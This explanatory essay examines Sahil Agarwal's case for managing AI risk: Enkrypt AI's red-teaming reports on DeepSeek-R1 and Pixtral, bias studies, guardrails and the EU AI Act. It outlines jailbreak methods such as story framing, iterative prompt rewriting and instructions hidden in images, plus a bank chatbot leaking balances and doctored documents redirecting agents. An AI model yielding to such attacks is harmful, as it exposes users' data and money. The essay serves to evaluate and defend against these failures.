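# Sahil Agarwal on jailbreaks, bias and managing AI risk in companies

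## Who Sahil Agarwal is and what he argues

Sahil Agarwal is an applied mathematician who co-founded Enkrypt AI, a company that attacks language models to find where they fail and sells software to contain the failures. He has been its chief executive since 2022. Anaconda, best known for distributing packages for the programming language Python, bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026.

Language models are programs that generate text using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. Most businesses that use one either rent access from a maker such as OpenAI or Google or download a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are public. They then add their own instructions and data. The maker has usually trained the model to refuse some requests. Agarwal argues that this training fails too easily for a business to rely on it, and that the business bears the consequences when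 it fails.

### From Yale to Enkrypt AI

Agarwal spent almost a decade in academia. In an interview for MLOps Weekly Podcast's *AI Security & Governance with Sahil Agarwal*, he said that his doctorate at Yale was on algorithms for data, mainly from astrophysics and geophysics, and that this work led him into machine learning and its security and privacy problems. He then led the AI work at Accrete AI, a start-up that built models for large clients. His title was Chief AI Officer, according to Anaconda's *Sahil Agarwal*, a short official biography. The clients included the US Department of Defense, JPMorgan and Warner Music. In that job he noticed that the client held the valuable data, a start-up held the model that could analyse it, and each had something to lose by sharing what it held with the other.

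Agarwal met Prashanth Harshangi, the other founder, during their doctoral studies at Yale. According to Agarwal's interviewer on Fund/Build/Scale, a podcast about start-ups, the two were building models for big companies at separate firms when they decided to start a company together to deal with AI's bias and security problems. Harshangi became chief technology officer. Enkrypt AI (2024) and Anaconda both give 2022 as the founding year, although Agarwal once said 2023 in conversation. The company raised $2.35 million in February 2024, when it had no revenue, in a round led by the investment firm Boldcap.

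### A problem that kept changing

The company's name dates from its first idea. In August 2023, in an interview for Failing to Success' *Secure AI Model Deployment* (2023), Agarwal described how the maker of a model could let other companies use it without losing its intellectual property. He was still working on this when he spoke to MLOps Weekly in early 2024. (The podcast page carries no date, but he refers to a chatbot mishap of December 2023 as having happened "just in December".) Companies normally send their data to wherever the model runs, but Agarwal wanted to "bring models to data". The maker would ship the model in a locked form to the customer's own servers, where the customer could run it but not copy the weights, and the customer's data would never leave those servers. Encryption was only one way to do that, and he conceded that the name was "probably a misnomer".

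Companies could also use the same locks on models they had built themselves. Agarwal gave the example of a model trained on data that by law has to stay in the European Union. He reasoned that the model should stay there too, and that a control could make it run only in a data centre inside the EU, even if a developer had a copy of the files. He was also working with a public company that wanted to meet the rules of FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for federal agencies. Some of the company's employees had models on their laptops. They could be fired for taking those laptops abroad, but the company relied mostly on trust to enforce the rule, so Enkrypt AI was building a control that would stop the model from working once the laptop left the country.

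These dangers are theft, leaks and a model in the wrong country, which have little to do with what a model writes. By February 2024, though, Enkrypt AI was already selling a broader product, Sentry. In VentureBeat's *Enkrypt raises seed round to create a control layer*, Agarwal described it as a gateway between users and models. It checked every exchange for private data, toxic or off-topic content, and attempts to manipulate the model.

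That last job brings in four terms that the rest of his argument depends on. Suppose a furniture shop puts a customer-service chatbot on its website, and the maker of the underlying model has trained it to refuse to write abuse. A customer asks for an insulting message to a delivery driver who came late, and the chatbot declines. The customer then asks for a comedy scene in which an angry man tells a driver what he thinks of him, and the chatbot writes the insult. The second request is a **jailbreak**, an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should have made it refuse.

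The shop wants to find this out before its customers do, so it pays people to attack the chatbot as a hostile user would. This is called **red teaming**. If the testers send 200 disguised requests for abuse and 30 of them work, the **attack success rate**, the share of test attacks that produced the unwanted output, is 15%. The shop can then add a **guardrail**, a filter or rule outside the model that checks inputs and outputs and can block them. If the testers send the same 200 requests again and 4 get through, the rate has fallen to 2%.

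The 15% figure applies only to those 200 requests. It does not mean that 15% of customers will see an insult, since hardly any ask for one, and more inventive testers might well have got a higher figure from the same chatbot. A real example has the same limits. VentureBeat reported that Sentry found jailbreaks worked 6% of the time at a Fortune 500 company using Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and cut this to 0.6%. The article doesn't describe the attacks, so the tenfold drop could come from a filter that stops most attackers or from one that stops a particular list of prompts.

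A year later, in the Business of Tech podcast interview *The Future of AI Security* (30 March 2025), Agarwal said that Enkrypt AI's mission had moved on from encryption algorithms to managing the risks of AI applications over their whole life. The company would first simulate attacks on a customer's system to find its weak points, then monitor the system in use and contain the risks it had found, with each step informing the other.

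The next change came within weeks, when Enkrypt AI (2025) launched a set of products for AI agents in April 2025. Agents are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, for example to look up an account, send an email or run code. In a blog post that December, Agarwal wrote that his team had for years been building around the question of how companies can secure agents, "not just LLMs [large language models] or models". That is a generous account of the company's past, since he had talked to MLOps Weekly for nearly half an hour in early 2024 about models, data and where both may go without agents coming up.

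Anaconda announced the purchase on 4 August 2026 and gave agents as its main reason. Anaconda (2026) argued that a company that assigns real work to agents is exposed through every model the agents run on, every tool they call and every MCP server they connect to. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Enkrypt AI had been scanning these servers in bulk for vulnerabilities. Enkrypt AI's existing products continue under Anaconda, which sells them as a single loop of testing, run-time protection and compliance work.

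### Interviews, statements and a little signed writing

Agarwal's public record is mostly interviews and statements. The MLOps Weekly conversation is the most useful because it has a full transcript and the interviewer, Simba Khadder, pressed him on several points. The Fund/Build/Scale interview, also from 2024, lasts 33 minutes but is largely about immigration, investors and leading a team. The Business of Tech episode lasts 17 minutes. In Truth in IT's video *Enkrypt.ai* (2024), Agarwal discusses the Sentry gateway and attacks on models with the analyst Mike Matchett.

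The statements are much shorter, usually two to four sentences in a press release about a funding round, a test report or the sale. News outlets then repeat them. For example, Capacity Media's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals* has his comment on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in the same words as the company's release, so the two count as one statement. He has also written posts for the company blog under his own name, including the one about agents and a notice of a colleague's appointment. A longer post about the sale ends with the names of both Agarwal and David DeSanto, Anaconda's chief executive, but it includes a sentence that the press release attributes, in nearly the same words, to Agarwal alone. In material like this, it is often impossible to separate what he thinks from what his company wanted to announce.

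### The argument

Put together from these sources, his case comes to four linked claims:

- Language models fail under attack. People who try can get them to produce what their makers trained them to refuse.
- Models carry bias, and this shows up without any attacker.
- These failures turn into legal, brand and security costs for the company that deployed the model.
- The company therefore has to build safety in before launch and keep checking afterwards.

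Agarwal is concerned with ordinary companies and the products they already have or are about to release, rather than machines that escape human control. In early 2024 he told MLOps Weekly that he did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years.

Agarwal has offered a reason in principle for the weakness of models, as well as test results. When Khadder suggested that hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with full confidence, might be impossible to cure, Agarwal agreed. He said that models imitate people and nobody can stop people from saying what they like, so the practical question is whether "you can build stuff around the models" that catches the bad output. This analogy proves little. Even if a model could write anything, we would still need to know how often it produces bad output and how hard an attacker has to work to get it, so the main evidence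 is the measured rates in Enkrypt AI's reports on DeepSeek-R1 and other models.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a company's own data for a particular task, makes his case more pressing. In the Truth in IT video, Agarwal and Matchett discuss how it leaves models more prone to hallucination and toxic output. Agarwal had also told MLOps Weekly that companies tend to try out an idea on a general model, then switch to a specialised or fine-tuned one for production. If he is right on both counts, many companies weaken their model just before the public uses it, and a safety test of the original model would not detect the change.

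Agarwal gives less attention to bias than to security, although he cites both as reasons for founding the company. His main point is that models used in hiring or education are "directly affecting human lives", so a company has to understand how the model works and whether it is fair, and keep people in charge of the judgement. A hiring model can rank applicants unfairly without anyone tricking it. Enkrypt AI stated the legal risk most plainly in *DeepSeek R1 AI model 11x more likely to generate harmful content* (2025), where it warned that biased output could break the EU AI Act and the US Fair Housing Act. Bias received less attention as the focus shifted to agents. Anaconda's announcement of the sale doesn't mention it, though it is still on the list of risks the product covers.

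Agarwal uses real incidents to explain why this should worry companies. In one from December 2023, a Chevrolet-branded chatbot recommended a Tesla or offered a car for a dollar (he was not sure of the details). He called such cases reputational and legal risks. This was not strictly a jailbreak, since safety training does not cover car prices. Users had got the chatbot to ignore the dealer's interests, which is a different failure with similar consequences. The Fund/Build/Scale host added the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot answered a bereaved customer's innocent question by promising a discount that did not exist. Agarwal thinks language models raise the stakes because they are no longer an extra feature and are "becoming the product".

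He also counts delay as a cost. He told Business of Tech that many companies spend heavily on AI projects that stall before release because nobody has settled the security and compliance questions. This part of his argument would hold even if attacks were rare, since a nervous legal department can stop a launch. But his only evidence for it is incidents and conversations with customers. He doesn't estimate what such failures cost or how often a successful attack harms a company. The least supported step in his argument is the inference that a company will be harmed because testers could make its model misbehave.

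Agents make that step shorter. A jailbroken chatbot produces text, so the damage to the furniture shop may be an embarrassing screenshot, but an agent with access to payments can move money. The post under Agarwal's and DeSanto's names describes scenarios in which a doctored document redirects an agent's tools without anyone noticing, a faked voice triggers an approval, or one bad instruction ends in a wire transfer. It names no company where any of these has happened.

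Agarwal has stated much the same conclusion throughout. In 2024, in DBTA's *$2.35M Funding Supercharges Enkrypt AI's GenAI and LLM Security Platform*, he said that wide adoption of language models had to rest on security, privacy and compliance. In 2026 he put it as "Trust can't be added after an agent ships". This is in some tension with what he sells, because a guardrail is by definition added to a finished model from outside. The two are consistent if he means that trust must be built into the company's own application. A business that rents a model cannot retrain it from scratch, but it can decide before launch which safeguards to put around the model, what the model can access and who monitors the results. Agarwal applied this even to DeepSeek-R1, which his company had just rated far worse than its American rivals. He said it might be viable for narrow uses if companies put guardrails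 around it and monitored it continuously.

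## Jailbreaks and bias: the tests behind his warnings

Agarwal's warnings rest mainly on three pieces of work by Enkrypt AI. The company published a study of bias in more than 50 models in October 2024, a report on DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and a report on two models from the French company Mistral that May. Newer models have since surpassed all the models tested, so the figures are not a guide to what a company can buy today. They are still evidence for his claims that models fail under attack and carry bias.

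### The DeepSeek-R1 report

Enkrypt AI announced its results on 31 January 2025, just after R1's launch set off a steep fall in technology shares. Its testers examined the model in five areas. The company's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) describes the bias tests, in which they asked R1 to link qualities, emotions, jobs or objects with people of different religions, races, genders and states of health. The full version, *Red Teaming Report on LLM DeepSeek R1* (2025), covers the other four. The testers tried to get harmful content, such as hate speech or help with crime, by hiding a request inside a story or using a method that kept rewriting the prompt in response to the model's answers. They also asked for malicious software in a range of programming languages, put dangerous questions about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, and gave the model the beginnings of offensive texts to complete.

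The report's ratios compare R1 with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude-3-Opus. The table gives R1's success rates and the rates these ratios imply for the other three models. For example, R1 produced harmful content in 45% of tests, 11 times o1's rate, so o1's rate must have been about 4% (45 / 11).

| Area | R1 | o1 | Claude-3-Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 83% | "similar" | 28% (3x) | "similar" |
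| Insecure code | 78% | 17% (4.5x) | 31% (2.5x) | 62% (1.25x) |
| Harmful content | 45% | 4% (11x) | 7.5% (6x) | 18% (2.5x) |
| Chemical, biological and related content | 13% | 4% (3.5x) | 4% (3.5x) | 6.5% (2x) |
| Toxicity | 6.68% | 2.7% (2.5x) | almost none | 1.5% (4.5x) |

The company's headline finding was that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to generate harmful output. That ratio depends as much on o1's low rate as on R1's high one. For a business choosing between R1 and GPT-4o, the ratio would have been 2.5.

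In every area, the headline list uses the comparison model that gives the largest usable ratio: o1 for harmful content and code, GPT-4o for toxicity, Claude-3-Opus for bias, and o1 and Claude-3-Opus together for chemical and biological content. Claude-3-Opus produced almost no toxic text, so a toxicity ratio against it would be meaningless. The list rounds the 4.5 ratios for code and toxicity down to 4. The choice of comparison model matters most for bias. Enkrypt AI found R1 about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, so the headline "3x more biased than claude-3-opus" mostly reflects an unusually low score for Claude-3-Opus.

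The smallest ratio in the table may be the most useful for Agarwal's general argument. If GPT-4o wrote malicious code in roughly 62% of tests, a company could not have solved the problem by switching from R1 to a well-known American model. In Enkrypt AI's press release, Agarwal said R1 might still suit "narrowly scoped applications" with safeguards, which was more measured than the headline. Using R1 this way seems reasonable only for internal tools that few strangers can send prompts to, since nearly half of the harmful-content attacks worked.

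The full report prints one answer from R1 in each area, and some are milder than their labels suggest. The press release described one as a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organisations, but it is an overview of how recruiters operate, and the aim stated in its introduction is to counter them. The code example shows an old MS-DOS technique that many harmless programs used. The chemistry example explains how a long-known chemical weapon damages DNA, and Computer Weekly noted in *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* that scientists had known about this for years. Enkrypt AI may have withheld worse answers as too dangerous to print. But if the printed answers counted as successful attacks, the rates include some output that many people would not call a failure by the model.

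### When success rates can be compared

The report's text doesn't give the number of prompts, the method for judging answers or the margins of error. If the testers used 100 prompts for harmful content, for example, o1's 4% would be four successes, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The ratio of R1's 45% to that rate could then be anywhere from 4.5 to 45. R1 would still look clearly worse than o1, but the figure of 11 would be very imprecise.

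More prompts would narrow that range, but the two rates might still measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

Unequal numbers of attempts violate the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one attack 392 attempts per request and the other a single final attempt. A request that gets through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99^392). Enkrypt AI's rewriting method also takes repeated attempts, but the report doesn't give the number or show that o1 faced as many as R1.

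The second condition often fails because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether each answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that each fail half of the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge can still report a failure rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers. The gap can be far larger when the judging method changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that the same kind of attack scored 96.0% under one method and 2.7% under another.

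These problems do not overturn the DeepSeek result. Errors of the size in that example could not account for the whole gap between 45% and 4%. Computer Weekly called Enkrypt AI's evidence preliminary, but reported that testers at the security company Palo Alto Networks had also got dangerous instructions out of R1. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt red teaming that serves only as an "existence proof". One successful attack shows that a model can fail, however the testers counted the rest. That is enough to support Agarwal's claim that models fail under attack, but supporting the "11 times" figure requires a stated number of prompts, equal attempts and a judge whose errors are known.

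### Instructions hidden in images

On 8 May 2025, Enkrypt AI (2025) published tests of Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b, two Mistral models that accept images as well as text. The testers hid instructions inside image files, where a filter that reads only the typed prompt would miss them. The company reported that the two models were 60 times more prone than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. Agarwal called the research "a wake-up call" and said the risks were not theoretical.

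A ratio of 60 means that GPT-4o and Claude failed at most 1.7% of the tests, even if Pixtral failed all of them. Davies reports in the Euronews article *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* that the tests used 500 prompts. These covered several kinds of harm, so the comparison models' failure rate may be based on only a few answers. The exact ratio hardly matters for this kind of content, though. Both Pixtral models gave detailed answers to a request that no model should help with, presenting them as prevention or education, and one such answer is enough to show a serious failure.

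Mistral told Euronews that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the report in detail. It also said it was partnering on red teaming of this kind with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Thorn told Euronews that it was not currently working with Mistral on any red teaming, although the two were in discussions. In its reply, Mistral did not dispute the report's figures.

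### A test for hidden stereotypes

Many models reject a stereotype when asked about it directly. Implicit bias is a stereotyped association that still shows in a model's word pairings or choices. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in more than 50 models. Agarwal and his three co-authors, who all worked at Enkrypt AI, adapted two tests developed by the psychologist Xuechunzi Bai and her colleagues.

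In the word-association test, a model gets two names, say Julia and Ben, and a list of words to divide between them. Suppose seven words concern weddings and seven concern offices. The score is Julia's share of the wedding words plus Ben's share of the office words, minus 1. If Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the maximum. If Julia gets four wedding words and three office words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 4/7 + 4/7 − 1 = 0.14. An even division gives 0, and a complete reversal of the stereotype gives −1.

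Kumar and colleagues then ignore the size of each score and keep only its direction. Any lean in one direction counts as full bias, any lean in the other counts as full bias with the opposite sign, and only exact balance counts as zero. A score of 0.14 therefore counts the same as a score of 1. The researchers average these values over many tests, so the result measures how consistently a model leans, not how far.

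In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and adverts for two jobs, such as engineer and housekeeper, and then recommends who should apply for which. GPT-4o labels the answers, and the scale again runs from leaning fully one way to leaning fully the other. A model's final score is the average of its results on the two tests.

The scores ranged from 6% for Google's Gemma-2-27b to 99% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Newer and larger models did not always do better. Among Meta's smallest Llama models, the score rose from 40% in Llama 2 to 73% in Llama 3, then fell to 64% in Llama 3.1. OpenAI's scores fell to 59% with a version of GPT-4, rose to 81% with GPT-4o and fell again to 43% with o1-preview. The paper also makes the stronger claim that newer models are more biased, but its table does not support that.

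Agarwal drew on this work in a 2024 post on Enkrypt AI's blog, *The Urgent Need for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*. He singled out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had used candidates' names to match them to a job as a supervisor or a janitor, and wrote that Anthropic had not commented when his company shared the results. The warning is fair, but only seven models in the study's table had a lower bias score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

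The journal version of the original work supports his basic claim with evidence from outside the company. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with over 33,000 prompts and found stereotyped word associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In 98% of ambiguous cases on a standard bias test, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked the information to judge. But when it had to divide eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it gave all the pleasant words to "white" and all the unpleasant ones to "black".

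The two studies disagree about Claude-3-Opus, the comparison model for the "3x more biased" claim. Bai and colleagues found it among the most biased models on decisions. Kumar and colleagues gave it a lower bias score on decisions than GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and the larger Llama 2 models, all of which Bai's team had also tested. Refusals may explain part of the difference, because Claude-3-Opus often declined to choose and Enkrypt AI's formula would count a refusal as zero bias.

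In Enkrypt AI's earlier study, Claude-3-Opus scored 25% on word associations, 73% on decisions and 49% overall. R1's 83% is 3.4, 1.1 and 1.7 times those scores. Only the word-association ratio is close to the advertised one, though the tests may have changed between October and January. It is also unclear what an unbiased model would have scored. If 83% is simply the share of stereotyped choices between two people, choosing at random would score 50%.

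### From stereotypes to hiring decisions

The decision test differs from real hiring because the model invents the candidates, whereas real applicants bring their own CVs. In the example printed in the DeepSeek report, R1 gave one applicant an MBA and gave the other, who had a Hispanic surname, a high-school diploma. It then recommended the first for the executive job. The stereotype was in the careers R1 invented, and its recommendation followed sensibly from them.

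Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision task mirrors the word test, so its results may apply less to real life. They also found less bias when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science, and 100% of the time that they should study the humanities.

Experiments with fixed CVs often find preferences in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, invited applicants with White-sounding names to interview 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favored applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points.

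Enkrypt AI's study also covers several of these models, but the two sets of results match poorly. GPT-4o-mini had a bias score of 96%, including a perfect 100% on the decision test, but Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points. Llama-3.1-8B had a much lower bias score, 64%, and the largest racial gap of any model in the CV experiment. Claude 3 Haiku scored 89% and showed no clear racial gap, but it favoured women by 5.80 points.

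The size of the preference depends heavily on how the test is set up. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in simple tests where the prompt told the model not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so a manager reading it would not have noticed the bias.

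Having models choose directly between two people does not necessarily bring back the old stereotypes either. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of candidates using supplied documents, and swapped the gender labels to cancel out differences in quality. For desirable outcomes such as a promotion or a loan, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. They chose whoever came first in the prompt 57.2% of the time, so order mattered about as much as gender. The literature review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may also depend on how the task and the job advert are worded.

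These results support Agarwal's view that a model can treat applicants unfairly without any attacker, but they give much less support to choosing a model by a general bias score. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three contrived tests of gender stereotypes with three realistic writing tasks, including bedtime stories and language exercises. Of seven models, the one that scored least biased on the contrived tests was also the least biased in realistic use no more often than chance. Results on the realistic tasks also agreed poorly with each other, so a good result in one use is weak evidence of a good result in another.

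An employer would therefore have to test a model with its own job adverts, instructions and CVs, and count who gets an interview, because average scores can hide this. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested ten models on two tasks with limited places and found that common bias measures did not reliably reveal which groups lost out.

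## His remedy: repeated testing, guardrails and compliance

Agarwal's remedy also starts from the company's own application. In the loop he described to Business of Tech, the company simulates attacks, adds controls for the weaknesses they reveal, monitors the application, and then simulates new attacks.

### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot on its website. It rents a model, gives it the bank's fee schedule and product terms, and lets the chatbot look up customers' accounts. Before launch, testers send 400 hostile messages, and 24 of them work. In most of these, a tester claims to work for the bank and the chatbot reads out another customer's balance. In the others, the chatbot explains how to deceive a mortgage lender because the tester says the information is for a novel.

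The testers may still miss a lot. They may have written only in English, though many customers use other languages. They sent only hostile messages, so nobody noticed that the chatbot promises bereaved customers an overdraft-fee refund that the bank does not offer. If they had attacked the bare model instead of the bank's application, they would have missed the leak of balances, since the bare model has no accounts to look up.

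The bank now adds one guardrail that blocks messages from people claiming to be staff and another that blocks answers that help with fraud. The staff filter is a poor fix, because an attacker can claim to be the account holder's carer instead. A much better fix would be for the bank's database to reject every lookup outside the logged-in customer's account. Then no wording could get the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance. But no database setting can stop the chatbot from giving advice on fraud, so the bank has to rely on a filter for that.

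After launch, the bank logs conversations, and staff review the ones that the guardrails flag. An attack that gets past the guardrails may look like any other conversation in the log, so staff also need to read a random sample of unflagged ones. The log is also a new store of private data that the bank has to protect.

Six months later the testers resend their 400 messages, and only 2 work. Much of the improvement may come from building the guardrails around those messages, so a fair retest needs attacks that the builders have not seen. The bank should also test again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. For example, if the chatbot can now make payments, the earlier results do not cover its most dangerous ability.

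### Why the controls go outside the model

Agarwal takes this approach because he thinks nobody can stop a language model from inventing facts. He told the MLOps Weekly Podcast that a company could instead detect them by comparing the model's answer with the context the company had given it. In the bank's case, a guardrail would look for the bereavement refund in the fee schedule, fail to find it and block the answer.

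This check works only if the documents are accurate and complete. If the fee schedule is out of date, the guardrail will approve the wrong fee. If a customer asks about something the documents do not cover, the bank must either block an answer that may be correct or let an unchecked one through.

Agarwal also expected companies to keep using traditional machine learning, a simpler option, where the task and the possible answers are clearly defined. A credit-scoring model that outputs a number can be wrong, but it cannot invent a refund policy. The bank could leave lending decisions to such a model and use the chatbot only to explain its products, which seems better than any guardrail where it is possible.

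There is a case for outside controls even if models can in principle be stopped from making things up, because a business that rents a model has to wait for its maker to find out how. Besides outside controls, Enkrypt AI's customer guide *How to Navigate the EU AI Act* (2025) offers data for retraining the model itself to be safer, which the company says reduces risk by up to 70%.

### Keeping data from leaking

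Agarwal advised Business of Tech's listeners to guard against data leakage by keeping sensitive data on the client side and choosing trusted products. The bank could run an open model on its own servers, or it could replace names and account numbers with placeholders before a message leaves its servers and restore the originals in the answer.

Agarwal told MLOps Weekly that one client wanted to make its system "idiot-proof" because customers type in credit card and social security numbers even when they know they should not. A filter can catch a card number fairly easily because the format is fixed, but it is much less likely to catch a customer's description of her divorce from a local politician, even if the details identify them both.

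"Trusted" is also vague. The bank would want to know how long a supplier keeps messages, who can read them and whether the supplier trains models on them. The bank should ask the guardrail's supplier the same questions, since a guardrail run as an outside service also receives the messages.

### Does changing a model weaken it?

Agarwal and Harshangi co-wrote *Increased LLM Vulnerabilities from Fine-tuning and Quantization* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which bears directly on repeated testing. The paper examined two common ways of adapting a model, fine-tuning and quantization. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 3.5 at 4 bits. The rounding makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes how it behaves.

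The researchers tested open models from the Llama, Mistral and MosaicML families, along with fine-tuned and quantized versions. They ran a set of 50 harmful prompts three times and concluded that fine-tuning and quantization make models significantly easier to jailbreak. When they added Enkrypt AI's own guardrails, the attack success rate was 0% for every model.

Several base models already had attack success rates of 98–100%, so fine-tuning could hardly have made them worse. The effects of 4-bit and 8-bit compression differed between versions of Llama. The test also used only 50 prompts. A guardrail that lets through 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 50 (0.94^50), so the 0% result does not rule out a failure rate of that size.

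Other research gives good support to the claim about fine-tuning. The 2024 survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* cites two studies from 2023 in which fine-tuning weakened safety training, and notes that this can happen even when the new data are harmless. One explanation is that a model partly loses what it learned earlier as it learns the new task. The bank could therefore weaken its chatbot's safety training even by fine-tuning it on polite conversations with customers.

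Quantization has less consistent effects. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared the small open model Qwen3-4B with three compressed versions, using 300 prompts per test. The INT8 and INT4 versions store weights in 8 and 4 bits, and the AWQ version uses a method that better preserves the most important weights.

| Version | Harmful requests fulfilled | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
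| Uncompressed | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| INT8 | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% |
| INT4 | 19.0% | 53.7% |

INT4 did worst on both measures. Harmful answers rose by 13 out of 300, which could be chance, but deceptive answers rose by 33, which is harder to attribute to chance. AWQ made the model slightly less likely to fulfil harmful requests. In a smaller model, INT4 raised the rate of harmful answers from 57% to 78%, but 42% of its answers were also stuck in repetition, so some of that rise may have come from the model malfunctioning rather than becoming more dangerous.

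Agnihotri and colleagues recommend auditing a model after compressing it, which seems right because compression could make it more or less safe. A company that both fine-tunes and compresses its model has even less evidence to rely on. *AQUA-LLM* (2025), a study of models that answer cybersecurity questions, noted that most researchers had examined the two changes separately. This evidence supports testing the exact version that a company releases, and testing again after each change. It does not show that an unchanged chatbot gets weaker with time, but retesting one is still worthwhile because people invent new attacks.

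### What guardrails miss and what they block

Attackers can also adapt to a guardrail. Khadder, the MLOps Weekly host, compared the problem to web search, where huge numbers of people have a financial reason to manipulate the results. Agarwal agreed but did not explain how a guardrail would cope with such attackers. Independent researchers recently took defences that had stopped nearly every attack in their original tests, designed new attacks against each one, and got past most of them.

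EU lawmakers also expect people to get round guardrails. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act, bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. It lists guardrails as a possible safeguard, but lawmakers also expect providers to respond when users get past them.

Stricter guardrails block more harmless requests. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 harmless messages and 100 attacks a month, and the guardrail stops 95% of the attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless messages. The guardrail will block 95 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, so more than nine in ten blocked messages will be harmless. One might come from a fraud victim asking how thieves copy cards. A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of 0%, so a low attack success rate means little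 without the rate of wrongly blocked messages.

How strict the filter should be depends on what the five remaining attacks can do. If the chatbot can only talk, the bank may lose more from 1,000 annoyed customers than from five embarrassing answers. If it can move money, the bank should probably accept annoying them. Monitoring also helps, because the bank can suspend an account after several blocked attempts to stop an attacker from trying again.

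### Regulation "out of fear"

When Agarwal spoke to MLOps Weekly in early 2024, he thought regulation was coming "more out of fear", because people did not understand the models and imagined they would become artificial general intelligence. He did not expect general intelligence within five years. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that public models could succeed half of the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. Whether such models count as general intelligence depends on the definition, but his forecast looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2024.

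The EU AI Act's requirements for ordinary companies also have little to do with fear of general intelligence. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas that the Act lists. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

Agarwal saw companies responding to the uncertainty about regulation in two ways. Some security and compliance chiefs confined AI to a sandbox with a few approved models and uses, and planned to widen it as the rules became clearer. Others told their staff to "go berserk" and planned to deal with the rules when they arrived. He did not say which he preferred, but added that regulations take a long time to discuss and even longer to enforce.

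He was right about the delay. The European Union's July 2026 amendment to its AI Act moved the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies that had waited gained 16 months to meet those duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that the August 2026 date still applied to the Act's transparency rules, which cover chatbots that deal with the public.

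### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses one in its work. The provider has most of the technical duties for a high-risk system. Article 9 describes risk management as "a continuous iterative process" that runs through the system's whole life, which is close to Agarwal's loop. Before release, the provider must test the system for its intended purpose and against measures chosen in advance. It must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and prevent or correct them. After release, it must keep a monitoring system and plan, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

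Article 15 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its outputs, including, where appropriate, attempts that use inputs designed to make the model err. The article sets no maximum attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

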